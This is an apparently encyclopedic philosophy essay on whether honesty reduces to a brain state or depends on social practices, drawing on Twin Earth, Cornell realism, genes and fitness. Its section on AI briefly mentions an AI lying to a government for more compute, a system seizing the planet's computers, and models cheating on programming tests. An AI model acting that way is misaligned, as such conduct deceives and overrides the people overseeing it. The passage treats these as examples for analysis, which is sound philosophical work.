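The sociologist Gabriel Abend argues in *Thick Concepts and the Moral Brain* (2011) that neuroscientists study "thin" judgements about what is right or permissible, and have neglected thick concepts such as cruelty, integrity and exploitation. He thinks thick concepts cast doubt on the idea of a hardwired moral capacity that all humans share, so a few extra experiments would not fix the problem. For example, nobody could think of an act as a breach of professional integrity in a society with no professions. *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology* adds that people use thick concepts more often than thin ones when they think about important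 moral questions.

Newer studies have partly answered the complaint. Hopp and colleagues could tell from brain scans which category of wrongdoing, such as cheating, a person was judging. But participants in these studies mostly rated how wrong an act was. They were not asked whether it was cheating, which honest people often disagree about. Abend's point also concerns what a person must have learned, and an exact duplicate of that person would have the same brain without having learned it.

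### What surroundings do to conduct

Psychologists have found that conduct depends heavily on immediate surroundings. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 seminary students to walk to another building and give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. The researchers had told some students they had plenty of time, some that they were just on time, and others that they were late.

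| What the student had been told | Offered help |
|---|---|
| Plenty of time | 63% |
| Just on time | 45% |
| Late | 10% |

Half of the talks were about the Good Samaritan, a parable about stopping to help an injured stranger. The topic made no statistically significant difference.

Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that findings like these leave little evidence for character traits as most people understand them. John Doris drew a more moderate conclusion in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepted that people may have very local traits, such as honesty in exams when a teacher is present, but doubted that many have honesty in general. One of his main sources was a study from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated on one kind of test was only slightly more likely to cheat on another, with an average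 correlation of about 0.23.

That number is less damaging than it looks. A single test of honesty is as unreliable as a single exam question, and psychologists can estimate how well a whole set of tests would do:

> R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between single tests, n is the number of tests in a set, and R is the expected correlation between a child's total scores on two such sets. With r = 0.23 and nine tests in each set, R is about 0.73. So some children are more honest than others over many occasions, even though one occasion isn't enough to tell which.

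The seminary experiment can also be read in more than one way. The late students had a reason to hurry because someone was waiting for them. In a later experiment, Batson and other colleagues found that hurry reduced helping much more when the experimenter was relying on the participants to arrive. Some of the students who walked past may have been torn between two obligations rather than callous. A virtue ethicist can add that virtue is supposed to be rare, so we should expect most people to lack it.

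None of these replies shows where a stable trait comes from. A child might be honest across nine tests because of something lasting in her brain, or because the same parents question her every evening. In *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses* (2017), the philosophers Mark Alfano and Joshua August Skorburg distinguish two ways character could depend on other people. Character is *embedded* if other people help to cause and maintain it, and *extended* if they are part of it. Alfano and Skorburg base their argument for extended character on feedback between close friends, who form expectations of each other, live up to them, and so strengthen them. At some point, they suggest, it makes more sense to treat the friends as one system than as two people who influence each other.

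Good evidence supports embedding. In a 1975 experiment, schoolchildren who were told they were tidy later dropped less litter than children who were told they ought to be tidy. Extension is harder to establish, because two things can constantly influence each other without one being part of the other, as a thermostat and a room do.

Suppose a shopkeeper counts the till every night with her business partner. The partner dies, and within a month she is taking money. We would probably say that the partner had kept her honest, meaning that she was never very honest herself. Lewis said much the same about Willie, a pacifist who was dangerous to bother because of his big brother. But suppose instead that the partner had helped her see which of her ways of saving money were really cheating, and that after his death she is as scrupulous as ever about the cases they discussed but slower to notice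 new ones. She has certainly lost help in exercising her honesty, but it is hard to think of an observation that would show whether she has also lost part of the honesty itself.

### Causes and parts

Someone who identifies honesty with a brain state can accept nearly all of this. People learn honesty from others and often need others to help them stay honest. But a cause of something need not be part of it, just as a baker is not part of the bread.

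We classify some things by their causes. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it. The same condition caused by a lamp would not be sunburn, although a doctor would treat it the same way. Honesty doesn't seem to depend in this way on a person's history with a social practice. If a surgeon copied an honest person's synaptic weights into someone else, and the recipient then noticed deceptive remarks, hated making them and handed back excess change, most of us would trust him with the till. We might hesitate to give him credit for his honesty, since he had done nothing to acquire it, but whether he deserves credit is a separate question from whether he is honest.

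The practice view is more plausible as a claim about the present. A promise, a debt or a price exists now only because people now treat certain words and objects in certain ways, and honest acts often involve such things. But they are things an honest person deals with, and they are no more part of her honesty than plants are part of a gardener's skill. A defender of the practice view needs cases where the practice makes a difference to the agent and not just to what she is dealing with, and the phone case comes closest.

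### Reduction at the scale of a society

Even if some of honesty lies outside the individual, it may not lie outside physics. A practice of promising consists of people with brains, who make sounds, keep diaries and complain when others let them down. So there are two claims that a reductionist might make:

According to the individual thesis, two people with the same internal state are equally honest. According to the social thesis, two people with the same internal state are equally honest if they also live in physically identical societies with identical histories.

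Clara and Delia are a problem only for the individual claim, because their societies differ. Someone can give up that claim, keep the social claim, and say that honesty depends on a larger physical system than the brain. As with starlight, the first reduction would have failed and a broader one would have succeeded. The identity view would be false, but a full description of the society would still account for everything about honesty.

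The social claim is weak, though, because it only asserts supervenience, which does not explain anything by itself. A complete physical description of a country would include every promise in it, but only someone who already knew what a promise is could find them. MacIntyre would expect this, since he thinks outsiders cannot judge the goods of a practice. The problem of shared mistakes arises again at this scale, because a physical description of a town where everyone keeps mistaken refunds would not show whether they are all cheating.

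A useful reduction to social facts would therefore need a level of description between individual molecules and moral terms. MacIntyre thinks that his account makes testable predictions at about this level. It implies, for example, that people in a society without virtues would recognise only external goods and would compete for them without limit. As evidence he cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who described the Ik of Uganda as almost wholly selfish during a famine. This is a poor example, because later researchers who worked with the Ik disputed Turnbull's description. But the prediction is reasonable, and sociologists could test it on less extreme cases, such as professions before and after they start to pay by results.

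### Hermits, dissenters and corrupt practices

Suppose that an honest woman leaves her village and lives alone on a mountain for 20 years. If honesty required current participation in a practice, she would have lost it when she shut her front door. Almost nobody would say this. Aristotle thought that a person keeps her virtue while asleep, and a hermit seems to be in a similar position, since she would give correct change if anyone ever came to buy her honey. MacIntyre does not have to disagree, because he says explicitly that people exercise virtues outside practices too. But then the most that the practice view can require is a past connection to a practice, or a readiness to take part in one, and readiness could be a state of the hermit's brain. (Someone who had been alone from birth is a harder case, for reasons that resemble Kripke's.)

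Dissenters are a problem for any version of the view that makes the practice the final authority. An accountant may discover that everyone in her profession hides a certain kind of loss, and call it fraud. She departs from current practice, but she may well be the only honest person among her colleagues. MacIntyre has a good answer to this, which is to distinguish practices from the institutions that house them, as medicine differs from a hospital and chess from a chess club. Institutions have to deal in money and status, and they tend to corrupt the practices they support. Practices could not resist this corruption, he says, without honesty, justice and courage. On this account, the dissenting accountant is defending accountancy against the firms that employ accountants.

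The answer works when the practice has good aims of its own, but some practices may not. A gang of skilled swindlers has a cooperative activity, high standards, apprentices and a history. Its members may take pride in an elegant fraud apart from the money, and they have to be truthful with one another about their mistakes. Their truthfulness seems to qualify as a virtue under the first definition. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre accepts that some practices may be evil. He presents his definition as only the first of three stages, and in the later ones he asks how a quality fits into a whole human life and into a moral tradition. These stages may well rule out the swindlers, but they do so by adding a standard from outside the practice.

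Taking part in a practice isn't enough to make someone honest. MacIntyre grants that a great violinist can be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited. Such people depend on the virtues of others to keep the practice going. Two violinists in the same orchestra can therefore differ in honesty, and the natural place to look for the difference is inside them.

### Practice-based views of AI

Practices have recently become a theme in writing about AI. *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay by Peli Grietzer in The Gradient, argues that rational people do not direct their actions at final goals, and that AI systems shouldn't either. A mathematician, for instance, tries to do excellent mathematics, which is excellent partly because it leads to more excellent mathematics. Grietzer takes this idea from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that work that is good in one way, such as being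 elegant, tends to lead to work that is good in other ways. Grietzer's general formula is to "promote x x-ingly", so someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly.

An AI system that aims to maximise the number of true beliefs in the world might lie to a government to get more computers for its educational project. A system that treated honesty as a practice in Grietzer's sense would not, because the lie would be a bad move within the practice. By the same reasoning, he says, a system devoted to mathematics should not seize the planet's computers to prove more theorems, though he admits that the boundaries of a practice are not always so clear.

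Grietzer defines a practice somewhat differently from MacIntyre, as a network of actions, tendencies to act, standards for judging actions, and resources, in which actions that score well by the standards reliably lead to more actions that score well. The definition does not refer to other people, so a solitary agent could have such a network, and Grietzer hopes that training can instil this way of reasoning in AI systems. His proposal is therefore compatible with the view that honesty is an internal state. On that view, he is suggesting that the state should be a way of judging each act by the same standard that the act is meant to promote.

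Noller is closer to the practice view. He discusses Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic in which a model learns to revise its answers in line with written principles. He thinks the resulting models behave in stable, norm-guided ways but have no virtue or character in Aristotle's sense, because virtue requires a body, feelings and practical judgement. He would use the term "Artificial Moral Character" only to analyse how people build their moral commitments into technical systems. He argues that ethical attention should then shift from the model to the whole arrangement of designers, users and institutions, which he calls Extended Morality.

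The two halves of this position have different grounds. Noller denies models virtue because of what they lack as individuals, and someone who thinks human honesty is entirely a matter of the brain could agree with him. The argument in Extended Morality does not depend on models lacking anything. Even if a model had perfect character, we would still want to know who had deployed it, for what purpose, and who would answer for the results.

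Jakob Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) tries to combine inner capacities with shared activity in a simulation. Its agents have separate dispositions for different virtues and adjust them through experience while sharing limited resources. A measure of how well an agent's life is going, modeled on Aristotle's idea of flourishing, guides the learning. The agents learned to cooperate. Their dispositions are internal, since they can be read from the program, but whether a setting is good depends on the world the agents share. A setting that is generous in one population could be ruinous in another. The same was true in the vitamin case, except that here Stenseke, not the agents, chose what flourishing would mean.

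The same questions arise about the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it sets a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies. A critic can say that the document only lists the traits of a good character, and that nobody becomes honest by memorising a description of honesty. Anthropic can reply that it trains the model on the document, which shapes the model's weights much as an upbringing shapes a person's brain. Studies in which narrow training caused broad changes in a model's conduct make this reply more plausible, but they don't show that the result is a character that holds up under temptation. The dispute is mostly about how deeply training changes the model, which is a question about internal states.

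Most people who use Anthropic's models think it is fine to tell a white lie, such as praising a great-aunt's hat they dislike. Anthropic has asked its models to follow a stricter code, closer to the Lutheran one, that bans white lies. So a model does not simply inherit the standards of the people it talks to.

### Whether use makes a model a participant

People now use language models to write contracts, check accounts and draft apologies, but this does not show that the models take part in those practices. Chess engines, for example, play far better than any human and have changed how people play, yet they have no stake in the game and neither cheat nor refrain from cheating.

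For MacIntyre, entering a practice means accepting the authority of its standards and the inadequacy of one's own performance. Language models come closer to doing this than chess engines do. If a user objects that a model's summary of a contract is misleading, the model can respond with an acknowledgement of the mistake, an explanation and a better summary. But its weights stay the same, so the next user may get the same misleading summary, whereas an apprentice has to retain corrections to progress in a trade. Developers can train later versions on such corrections, in which case the practice does shape the model, but the developers decide which corrections count. Fenoglio would add that a model has no standing among people who can penalise it or withdraw their trust. Users do often withdraw their trust, but the company bears the consequences.

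The child who plays for candy may be a better comparison. Training rewards a model for certain answers, and a model that has learned only to get high scores has, like the child, no reason not to cheat. Some models do cheat on programming tests when an honest solution is impossible. We could test whether a model has learned to care about more than its score by giving it chances to cheat that its training would have rewarded, in tasks unlike any it trained on. If it consistently reported the problem instead, this would be some evidence that it had learned to care about the quality of the program, or at least to behave as if it did. However, this would be a test of the model's internal dispositions, and a model could pass it without belonging to any community.

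AI models can have actual exact duplicates, like Clara and Delia, because a company can run the same weights in thousands of places at once. Suppose two copies receive identical text, and each tells a user, "I'll remind you on Friday." One copy runs in an app that reads such sentences and sets a reminder, and the other runs in an app that does not. On Friday, the first user gets the reminder and the second misses an appointment. Only the first copy kept its word, even though both had the same activations throughout.

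The two copies may still have been equally honest, since neither could tell which app it was in. If it was careless to promise a reminder, both were equally careless. An honest agent would have checked, or told the user that it wasn't sure the reminder would arrive. Keeping a promise depends on the surroundings, and so does the content of many obligations that honest people try to meet. But the cases of Clara, the hermit and the two copies don't rule out that the care an honest agent takes over what it says is an internal state.

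## Judging the comparison with water, genes and fitness

Philosophers who identify a moral property with a natural one often compare this to identifying water with H₂O. People drank water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. If honesty is a brain state, we may be in the same position, able to recognise honest people and talk about them without yet knowing what their honesty consists in.

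The comparison answers an argument from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore argued that someone who understands the words "pleasure" and "good" can still wonder whether pleasure is good, whereas nobody can wonder whether pleasure is pleasure. He concluded that goodness is not pleasure or any other natural property. By the same reasoning, honesty could not be brain state P, because we could know that Anna is in P and still ask whether she is honest. But a chemist in 1780 who understood the word "water" could wonder whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and it was. Two expressions can therefore differ in meaning and stand for the same thing, as Place argued about lightning. This removes an objection to identifying honesty with a brain state but gives no reason to do so, since it would equally defend identifying honesty with a state of the liver.

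### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, explained how people could talk about H₂O without knowing it. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that a different liquid fills its lakes and taps. This liquid has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, but it tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the people there call it "water". In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings, yet the first man's word applied to H₂O and the second man's to XYZ. (A man whose body was full of XYZ could not be an exact double, but Putnam has other examples without this flaw. In one, people on Twin Earth make their pots from molybdenum and call it "aluminium".)

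Putnam's explanation is that speakers attach the word to a sample. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", and from then on:

> x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the liquid in the glass

The definition assumes that the glass contains what speakers usually call water, so it fails if the glass contains gin. Scientists have to find out what makes something the same liquid. This may take a long time, and they may change their minds. Most speakers never need to know the answer. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm", like everyone else's, still applied only to elms.

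"Honesty" might work like "water" if we could point to some honest people and use the word for whatever internal state they share. *Reductionism in Ethics* objects that chemists began by observing water directly and then investigated its composition, and that nothing in the moral case is analogous. This seems right about goodness but less so about honesty, because researchers can observe people who seem honest and scan their brains. But they would have more trouble keeping dishonest people out of the sample than chemists had keeping out other clear liquids, since a good swindler can pass for an honest person for years.

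A variant of Twin Earth suggests that "honesty" works differently from "water". Suppose that explorers find a planet where people return lost purses, hate to mislead anyone and correct bills in the other party's favour, all for the same reasons as honest people on Earth. These dispositions depend on a brain state Q that is nothing like state P. If "honesty" worked like "water", the explorers should report that nobody on the planet is honest. Most of us would expect them to report that the people are honest and have unusual brains. So, in line with the role view, we seem to use "honesty" for anything that fills a certain role, rather than for whatever underlies the familiar examples.

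### Why water could not have been anything else

Kripke drew a stronger conclusion about water, which depends on how names work. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, illustrate it with Aristotle, who taught Alexander the Great but might have entered a different profession. In that case "the teacher of Alexander the Great" would have described someone else, whereas "Aristotle" would still have been our name for Aristotle. Kripke calls a word "rigid" if it stands for the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. He thought "water" and "H₂O" were both rigid, and the rest follows:

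1. "Water" stands for the same substance in every possible situation, and so does "H₂O".
2. Chemists discovered that the two words stand for one substance in the actual situation.
3. So they stand for one substance in every possible situation.
4. So water could not have been anything other than H₂O.

Kripke would say that when we seem to imagine water turning out to be XYZ, we are imagining another liquid that looks like water.

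Someone who identifies honesty with state P in the same way has to say that people in state Q have only fool's honesty, as iron pyrites is only fool's gold. This is hard to believe, because those people perceive, feel, choose and act as honest people do. Kripke himself argued similarly against identifying pain with a brain state, on the grounds that anything that feels like pain is pain. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to attract customers does have fool's honesty, but we call it counterfeit because of his reasons, which we can learn without examining his neurons.

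A defender of the identity view can narrow the claim to humans and say that honesty in humans is state P. That may be true, but "honesty in humans" then describes whatever fills the role in one species, much like "the teacher of Alexander". Kripke's argument doesn't apply to such a description, so the comparison with water no longer gives the identity view much support.

### Goodness as a cluster

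In the 1980s, Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink, known as the Cornell realists after the university where they worked or studied, applied the model to moral properties. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd proposed that a word refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include teaching, deference to experts, and rough methods of recognising instances. Through them, the property "regulates" the use of the word, though the regulation can be very imperfect. Seventeenth-century chemists who believed that matter consists of tiny stable particles were wrong about almost everything else, but this one belief was close enough to the truth for later chemists to build on.

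Boyd compared goodness to health and to biological species, which he called homeostatic clusters. He did not expect goodness to have a formula like water's. Members of a species share many features of anatomy and behaviour. No single feature is essential, but the features keep occurring together, partly because the animals interbreed. When one species is splitting into two, some populations are in between, and no further fact determines which species they belong to. An exact definition of a species would hide something important about how evolution works.

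On this account, goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperative work, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another. Boyd compares them to the economy, comfort and performance of a car, which conflict mainly when a designer pushes one too far. Mutual respect, democracy, education and rules of courtesy help hold the cluster together. Actions and character traits are good to the extent that they promote these goods or the mechanisms that hold them together.

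The Cornell realists compared moral properties with water, but they didn't claim to have found a moral equivalent of H₂O. Boyd thought that goodness was probably a physical property but that it might have no physical definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) says that the Cornell realists call their naturalism "non-reductive" mainly because they deny that anyone could define moral terms in purely descriptive language. It adds that aliens could be healthy with bodies nothing like ours, and that goodness may likewise have indefinitely many physical forms. The Cornell realists' view therefore gives little support to reducing honesty to one brain state.

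### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1991 with a thought experiment of their own, which Freiman (2014) describes in detail in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*. In it, a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness, regulates our use of "good" on Earth. The people of Moral Twin Earth also use "good" to praise actions and to decide what to do, but they feel guilt more strongly and sympathy less strongly than we do. As a result, a different property regulates their use of the word, such as conforming to a rule that everyone could follow.

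If Boyd is right, "good" stands for different properties on Earth and Moral Twin Earth. It would then be as pointless for people from the two planets to argue about whether it is good to kill one innocent person to save many as to argue about whether XYZ is water. Visitors who learned about XYZ would stop arguing, but visitors to Moral Twin Earth who learned what regulates the use of "good" there would continue, because they would think that the people there were wrong about what is good. Horgan and Timmons concluded that "good" does not refer to whatever regulates its use.

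*Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) replies that the story leaves out too much and is less convincing once the details are filled in. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* probably gives the best version of this reply. Critics tend to overlook Boyd's condition that the property must regulate the word in a way that lets people learn more about the property. We should therefore ask what would happen if people on both planets went on reasoning carefully and without bias.

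If the people of the two planets come to agree about goodness, then the same property was very probably regulating both words all along, and the planets had competing theories of it, which is what Horgan and Timmons say we should think. If they never agree, and there is a truth about goodness, then the people of at least one planet are failing to approach it for some reason. Perhaps they use the word for a different purpose, or their early beliefs were too far from the truth to build on, or they reason unreliably about goodness. Väyrynen argues that in each of these cases it is no longer clear that the two words mean the same, so the thought experiment doesn't give the clear verdict that the objection needs.

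This is a strong reply, but it depends on what we think about disagreements that never end. Many people feel that the two planets would still disagree, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend this reaction against an attempt to debunk it. Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, avoids the problem by describing a single person who keeps a moral belief while recognising that it doesn't match the facts that are supposed to fix what the word means. For example, she might grant that some property regulates how everyone uses "wrong" and still deny that acts with that property are wrong. Boyd could say that she is mistaken, like someone who denies that water is H₂O. But someone who knew all the chemistry and still denied this would seem confused about the word "water", whereas the moral dissenter seems to understand "wrong".

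Even if people on the two planets do mean different things, morality does not become a matter of opinion. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Boyd's remark that what each community was investigating would still be independent of its beliefs. Both communities could be stating facts, but the facts would be about different things, so neither community could tell the other that it was wrong.

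### What changes when the subject is honesty

Character traits fit Boyd's model better than goodness does in one respect, because people already use them to explain what others do. Sturgeon argued that Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain his deeds, and so helps to explain our belief that he was depraved, which we would not have held if he had not been. Oliveira and Perrine, in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, add on the Cornell realists' behalf that knowing a person's character lets us predict what they will do in new situations. They also argue that moral explanations do not have the standing of scientific ones. Even so, a trait such as honesty is at least the kind of thing that could cause behaviour and so regulate how we talk.

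Moral Twin Earth is also less of a threat to an account of honesty. Suppose people on another planet call someone "honest" if she never says anything false, even if she often misleads others with carefully chosen truths. We would probably say their word stands for literal truthfulness, and they could accept this. We might then argue about which trait is better, but that argument would be about goodness. Both sides could still agree about who has each trait and which brain states underlie it. Some of the original problem remains, because "honest" is a term of praise in both languages and neither side would gladly give it up.

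Boyd's model does not imply that moral dispositions are brain states, though. Suppose that honesty is a homeostatic cluster of noticing deception, disliking it, telling the truth and choosing honest friends. These tendencies may support one another within a person, since someone who hates lying has more reason to notice lies. Other people may also help keep them together by asking questions, checking accounts and complaining about cheating. Boyd says that the mechanisms behind a cluster can be part of its definition, as interbreeding is in some definitions of a species. The definition of honesty could therefore include social mechanisms as well as neural ones. Boyd leaves the question of which mechanisms belong in a definition to further research, so his model doesn't settle whether the identity view or the practice view is right.

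### What is in a glass of water

The philosophers of chemistry Paul Needham and Jaap van Brakel deny that being water is simply being a collection of H₂O molecules. Even in perfectly pure water, some molecules are always exchanging parts:

> 2 H₂O ⇌ H₃O⁺ + OH⁻

At 25 °C there is only about one H₃O⁺ ion for every 550 million water molecules, but these ions and the OH⁻ ions carry the current when pure water conducts electricity. Water molecules also attract one another through hydrogen bonds, which join them in shifting clusters. A typical bond lasts roughly a trillionth of a second. Without these bonds, water would probably be a gas at room temperature, as hydrogen sulphide is even though its molecules are heavier than water's.

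A single H₂O molecule is not wet and has no boiling point. Water has these properties because of what the molecules do together, including breaking apart. Needham argues that chemists can tell whether two samples are the same substance without mentioning molecules. For instance, mixing two gases at the same temperature and pressure raises their total entropy only if the gases are different.

It is also not obvious what should count as the same liquid. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, freezes at nearly 4 °C, and is poisonous to animals in large enough quantities, so it counts as water for some purposes but not others. Putnam was careful to write that "water" applies to things consisting of H₂O molecules, "or something like that". *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Kripke's belief in essences is untenable given how scientists classify things, and that without that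 belief Putnam cannot support his own verdict about Twin Earth.

A reductionist can respond that water is, more precisely, what H₂O molecules form when enough of them are together, including the ions and clusters. The chemistry therefore counts against a crude reduction of honesty to one type of neuron, or to one direction in a model's activations, but it is compatible with a reduction to an organised pattern of many interacting parts. Since everything in the reductionist's description of water is still inside the glass, the chemistry doesn't support the idea that honesty depends on anything outside the agent.

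### Genes

Biologists began talking about genes decades before they knew about DNA's role in heredity. They used the word for whatever caused the regular patterns they saw when breeding peas and fruit flies, not for a sample they could point to. The details are less tidy than in Kim's illustration of reduction, because classical genes and molecular descriptions correspond many-to-many, as the philosopher David Hull emphasised in the 1970s.

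A single pattern of inheritance can have many molecular causes. Albinism in humans is usually recessive, meaning a child has it only after inheriting an affected copy of a gene from each parent. Changes in any of several genes can cause it, so two parents with albinism can have a child with ordinary colouring if their changes are in different genes. Conversely, one molecular change can belong to several classical categories. The change that causes sickle-cell disease is recessive for severe anaemia, because one copy rarely causes it. But one copy gives some protection against malaria, so the same change looks dominant for that trait.

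No simple bridge law links being a recessive gene to having a certain DNA sequence. Biologists can still explain each case in molecular terms, so nobody concludes that inheritance involves anything beyond molecules. The same could hold for honesty if its neural basis differs from person to person. But molecular explanations can leave out what is most useful. Philip Kitcher argued in 1984 that the best explanation of why certain genes are inherited independently is that chromosomes pair up and then separate, and that describing the molecules adds little to it.

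### Fitness

A gene's effects depend on other genes, but these are usually in the same organism. An organism's fitness, meaning roughly how many offspring we should expect it to have, depends on where it lives. In the deserts of the American Southwest, some rock pocket mice have dark fur and live on old lava, while others have pale fur and live on sand. Owls more easily catch a mouse that stands out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse's fitness w is

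> w = s × b

where s is its chance of surviving to breed and b is the number of young it will have if it survives. A biologist picks up a dark mouse on the lava and puts it down on the sand a few kilometres away.

| Where the dark mouse lives | Chance of surviving (s) | Young if it survives (b) | Fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark lava | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Pale sand | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

The move has cut the mouse's fitness by more than half without changing its fur, its genes or its brain. Its new fitness has a physical basis, but that basis includes the colour of the sand and the eyesight of the owls. Fitness therefore fails the surroundings test, even though it is a scientifically respectable property.

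Fitness is also a disposition. Susan Mills and John Beatty argued in 1979 that it is a propensity to leave offspring, not the number an organism leaves. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other goes on to have a large family, the survivor was luckier but no fitter. Fitness is therefore a better example than keys for McKitrick's claim that some dispositions are extrinsic. In some species, fitness even depends on how other members behave, which gives defenders of the practice view a strong precedent in biology. Among side-blotched lizards, for instance, how well a male's mating strategy works depends on which strategies are common among his rivals.

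Like the key, though, the mouse has a property that the move did not change, which is that its fitness would be 3.0 on lava and 1.2 on sand. We can call this pair of figures the mouse's profile, and ask whether honesty is more like the mouse's fitness or its profile.

A cashier might report 95% of overpayments under a strict manager and 40% under a careless one. Most people would say that she was never very honest, but if honesty were like fitness, she would be honest in the first job and become dishonest by changing jobs. We judge her by both rates, and we expect both to be high in an honest person. A mouse can be very fit because it suits one place, but being honest includes not letting certain features of a place, such as whether anyone is watching, affect how you act. This favours the view that honesty is internal, although what counts as an overpayment still depends on prices that other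 people set.

### A checklist for comparisons

Three questions help to judge any comparison between a moral disposition and a scientific kind:

1. Did people pick out the kind by a sample or by a role?
2. Is the kind relational, so that a thing can gain or lose it through a change elsewhere?
3. Does the kind carry a standard of correctness, so that something can fall short of it?

| Kind | Sample or role | Relational | Standard of correctness |
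|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Sample | No | No |
| Classical gene | Role in inheritance | Partly, since its effects depend on other genes | At most a biological function |
| Fitness | Role in natural selection | Yes, to a habitat | No |
| Honesty | Mostly role | Disputed | Yes |

On the first question, honesty is closer to genes than to water, so we should expect its underlying states to vary. Bloomfield (2003) notes in *The Rules of "Goodness"* that "good", unlike "water", comes in degrees and has an opposite, and he recommends health as a better model. "Honest" also comes in degrees and has an opposite.

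The second question is harder because a property can be relational without being social. Freiman follows the philosopher Peter Geach in comparing "good" with "big". A big ant is smaller than a big elephant, but each is big for its kind. If "honest" worked like this, a woman could be an honest accountant and a dishonest friend, and there would be no single trait to look for. People sometimes talk this way, but we usually consider someone who lies to her friends less honest as a person, even if her accounts are perfect.

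Water, genes and fitness are least helpful on the third question. A mouse badly suited to the sand has not done anything wrong. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, points out that we let scientists tell us what water is, but we revise our views about what is good or just when our moral theory changes, not when scientific theory does. We would stop calling a clear liquid in some well water if chemists found that it was not H₂O, but if neuroscientists found state P in a man who routinely cheated his suppliers, we would decide that P was not honesty.

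## Judging the comparison with molecular structure

Opponents of reduction cite chemistry too. Some philosophers argue that a molecule's structure does not reduce to the physics of its parts. If that is true even of alcohol, honesty could fail to reduce to brain states without being strange or needing a supernatural explanation such as a soul.

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers would have found this argument odd. Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind "the whole of chemistry", and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too hard to solve. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*, Nagel treated chemistry as a model case of reduction. In the 1970s two chemists, Guy Woolley and Brian Sutcliffe, challenged this view by arguing that nobody could calculate a molecule's structure from a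 bare list of its electrons and nuclei and the forces between them.

### One equation for two substances

Ethanol is the alcohol in wine, and dimethyl ether is a gas used in spray cans. A molecule of either contains two carbon nuclei, six hydrogen nuclei, one oxygen nucleus and 26 electrons, but the atoms are connected differently, so chemists call the two compounds isomers. In ethanol, the oxygen atom sits between a carbon atom and a hydrogen atom, while in dimethyl ether it sits between the two carbon atoms. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at about −24 °C, mainly because the hydrogen on ethanol's oxygen forms hydrogen bonds with neighbouring molecules.

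Quantum mechanics describes a molecule by its wavefunction, Ψ, which gives the probability of finding the particles in any particular arrangement. Physicists find the possible wavefunctions by solving the Schrödinger equation:

> HΨ = EΨ, with H = Tₙ + Tₑ + V

E is the molecule's total energy. H, the Hamiltonian, combines the kinetic energy of the nuclei (Tₙ), the kinetic energy of the electrons (Tₑ), and the electrical attraction or repulsion between every pair of the 35 particles (V). To write H down, we need only the particles' masses and charges, which are the same for both isomers. Scerri, in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, concludes that calculations from this Hamiltonian give the same energy and other properties for both isomers, so the difference between them must come from somewhere else.

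That does not follow, because one equation can have many solutions. Similarly, a marble can come to rest in any hollow of an egg box, even though gravity and the box are the same each time. *The emergence of molecular structure from quantum theory* (2026), a physicist's blog post, notes that a shared Hamiltonian does not rule out solutions that describe each isomer.

Symmetry is a more serious difficulty. The full equation stays the same if left and right are swapped, the whole system is rotated, or two hydrogen nuclei are exchanged, and its solutions have the same symmetries. But real molecules are often lopsided. The philosopher Robin Hendry gives the example of hydrogen chloride, whose charge is unevenly distributed between its two ends. This unevenness helps explain why it is acidic, but according to the equation it averages to zero in any state of definite energy.

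### The Born-Oppenheimer approximation

Chemists calculate structures anyway, usually with a method that goes back to a 1927 paper by Max Born and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Nuclei therefore move slowly, and the electrons adjust to them almost at once. For the nine nuclei and 26 electrons of ethanol or dimethyl ether, the modern version goes roughly like this:

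1. Choose a position for each nucleus, and call the whole arrangement R.
2. Leave out the kinetic energy of the nuclei and solve the equation for the electrons alone, with the nuclei held at R. This gives an energy, λ(R).
3. Repeat this for other arrangements. The energies form a landscape, the "potential energy surface", and its low points are stable structures.
4. Put the kinetic energy of the nuclei back, and work out how they move on this landscape:

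> (Tₙ + λ(R)) θ(R) = E θ(R)

Here θ describes, roughly, how the nuclei spread out around a low point. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are two valleys in the same landscape.

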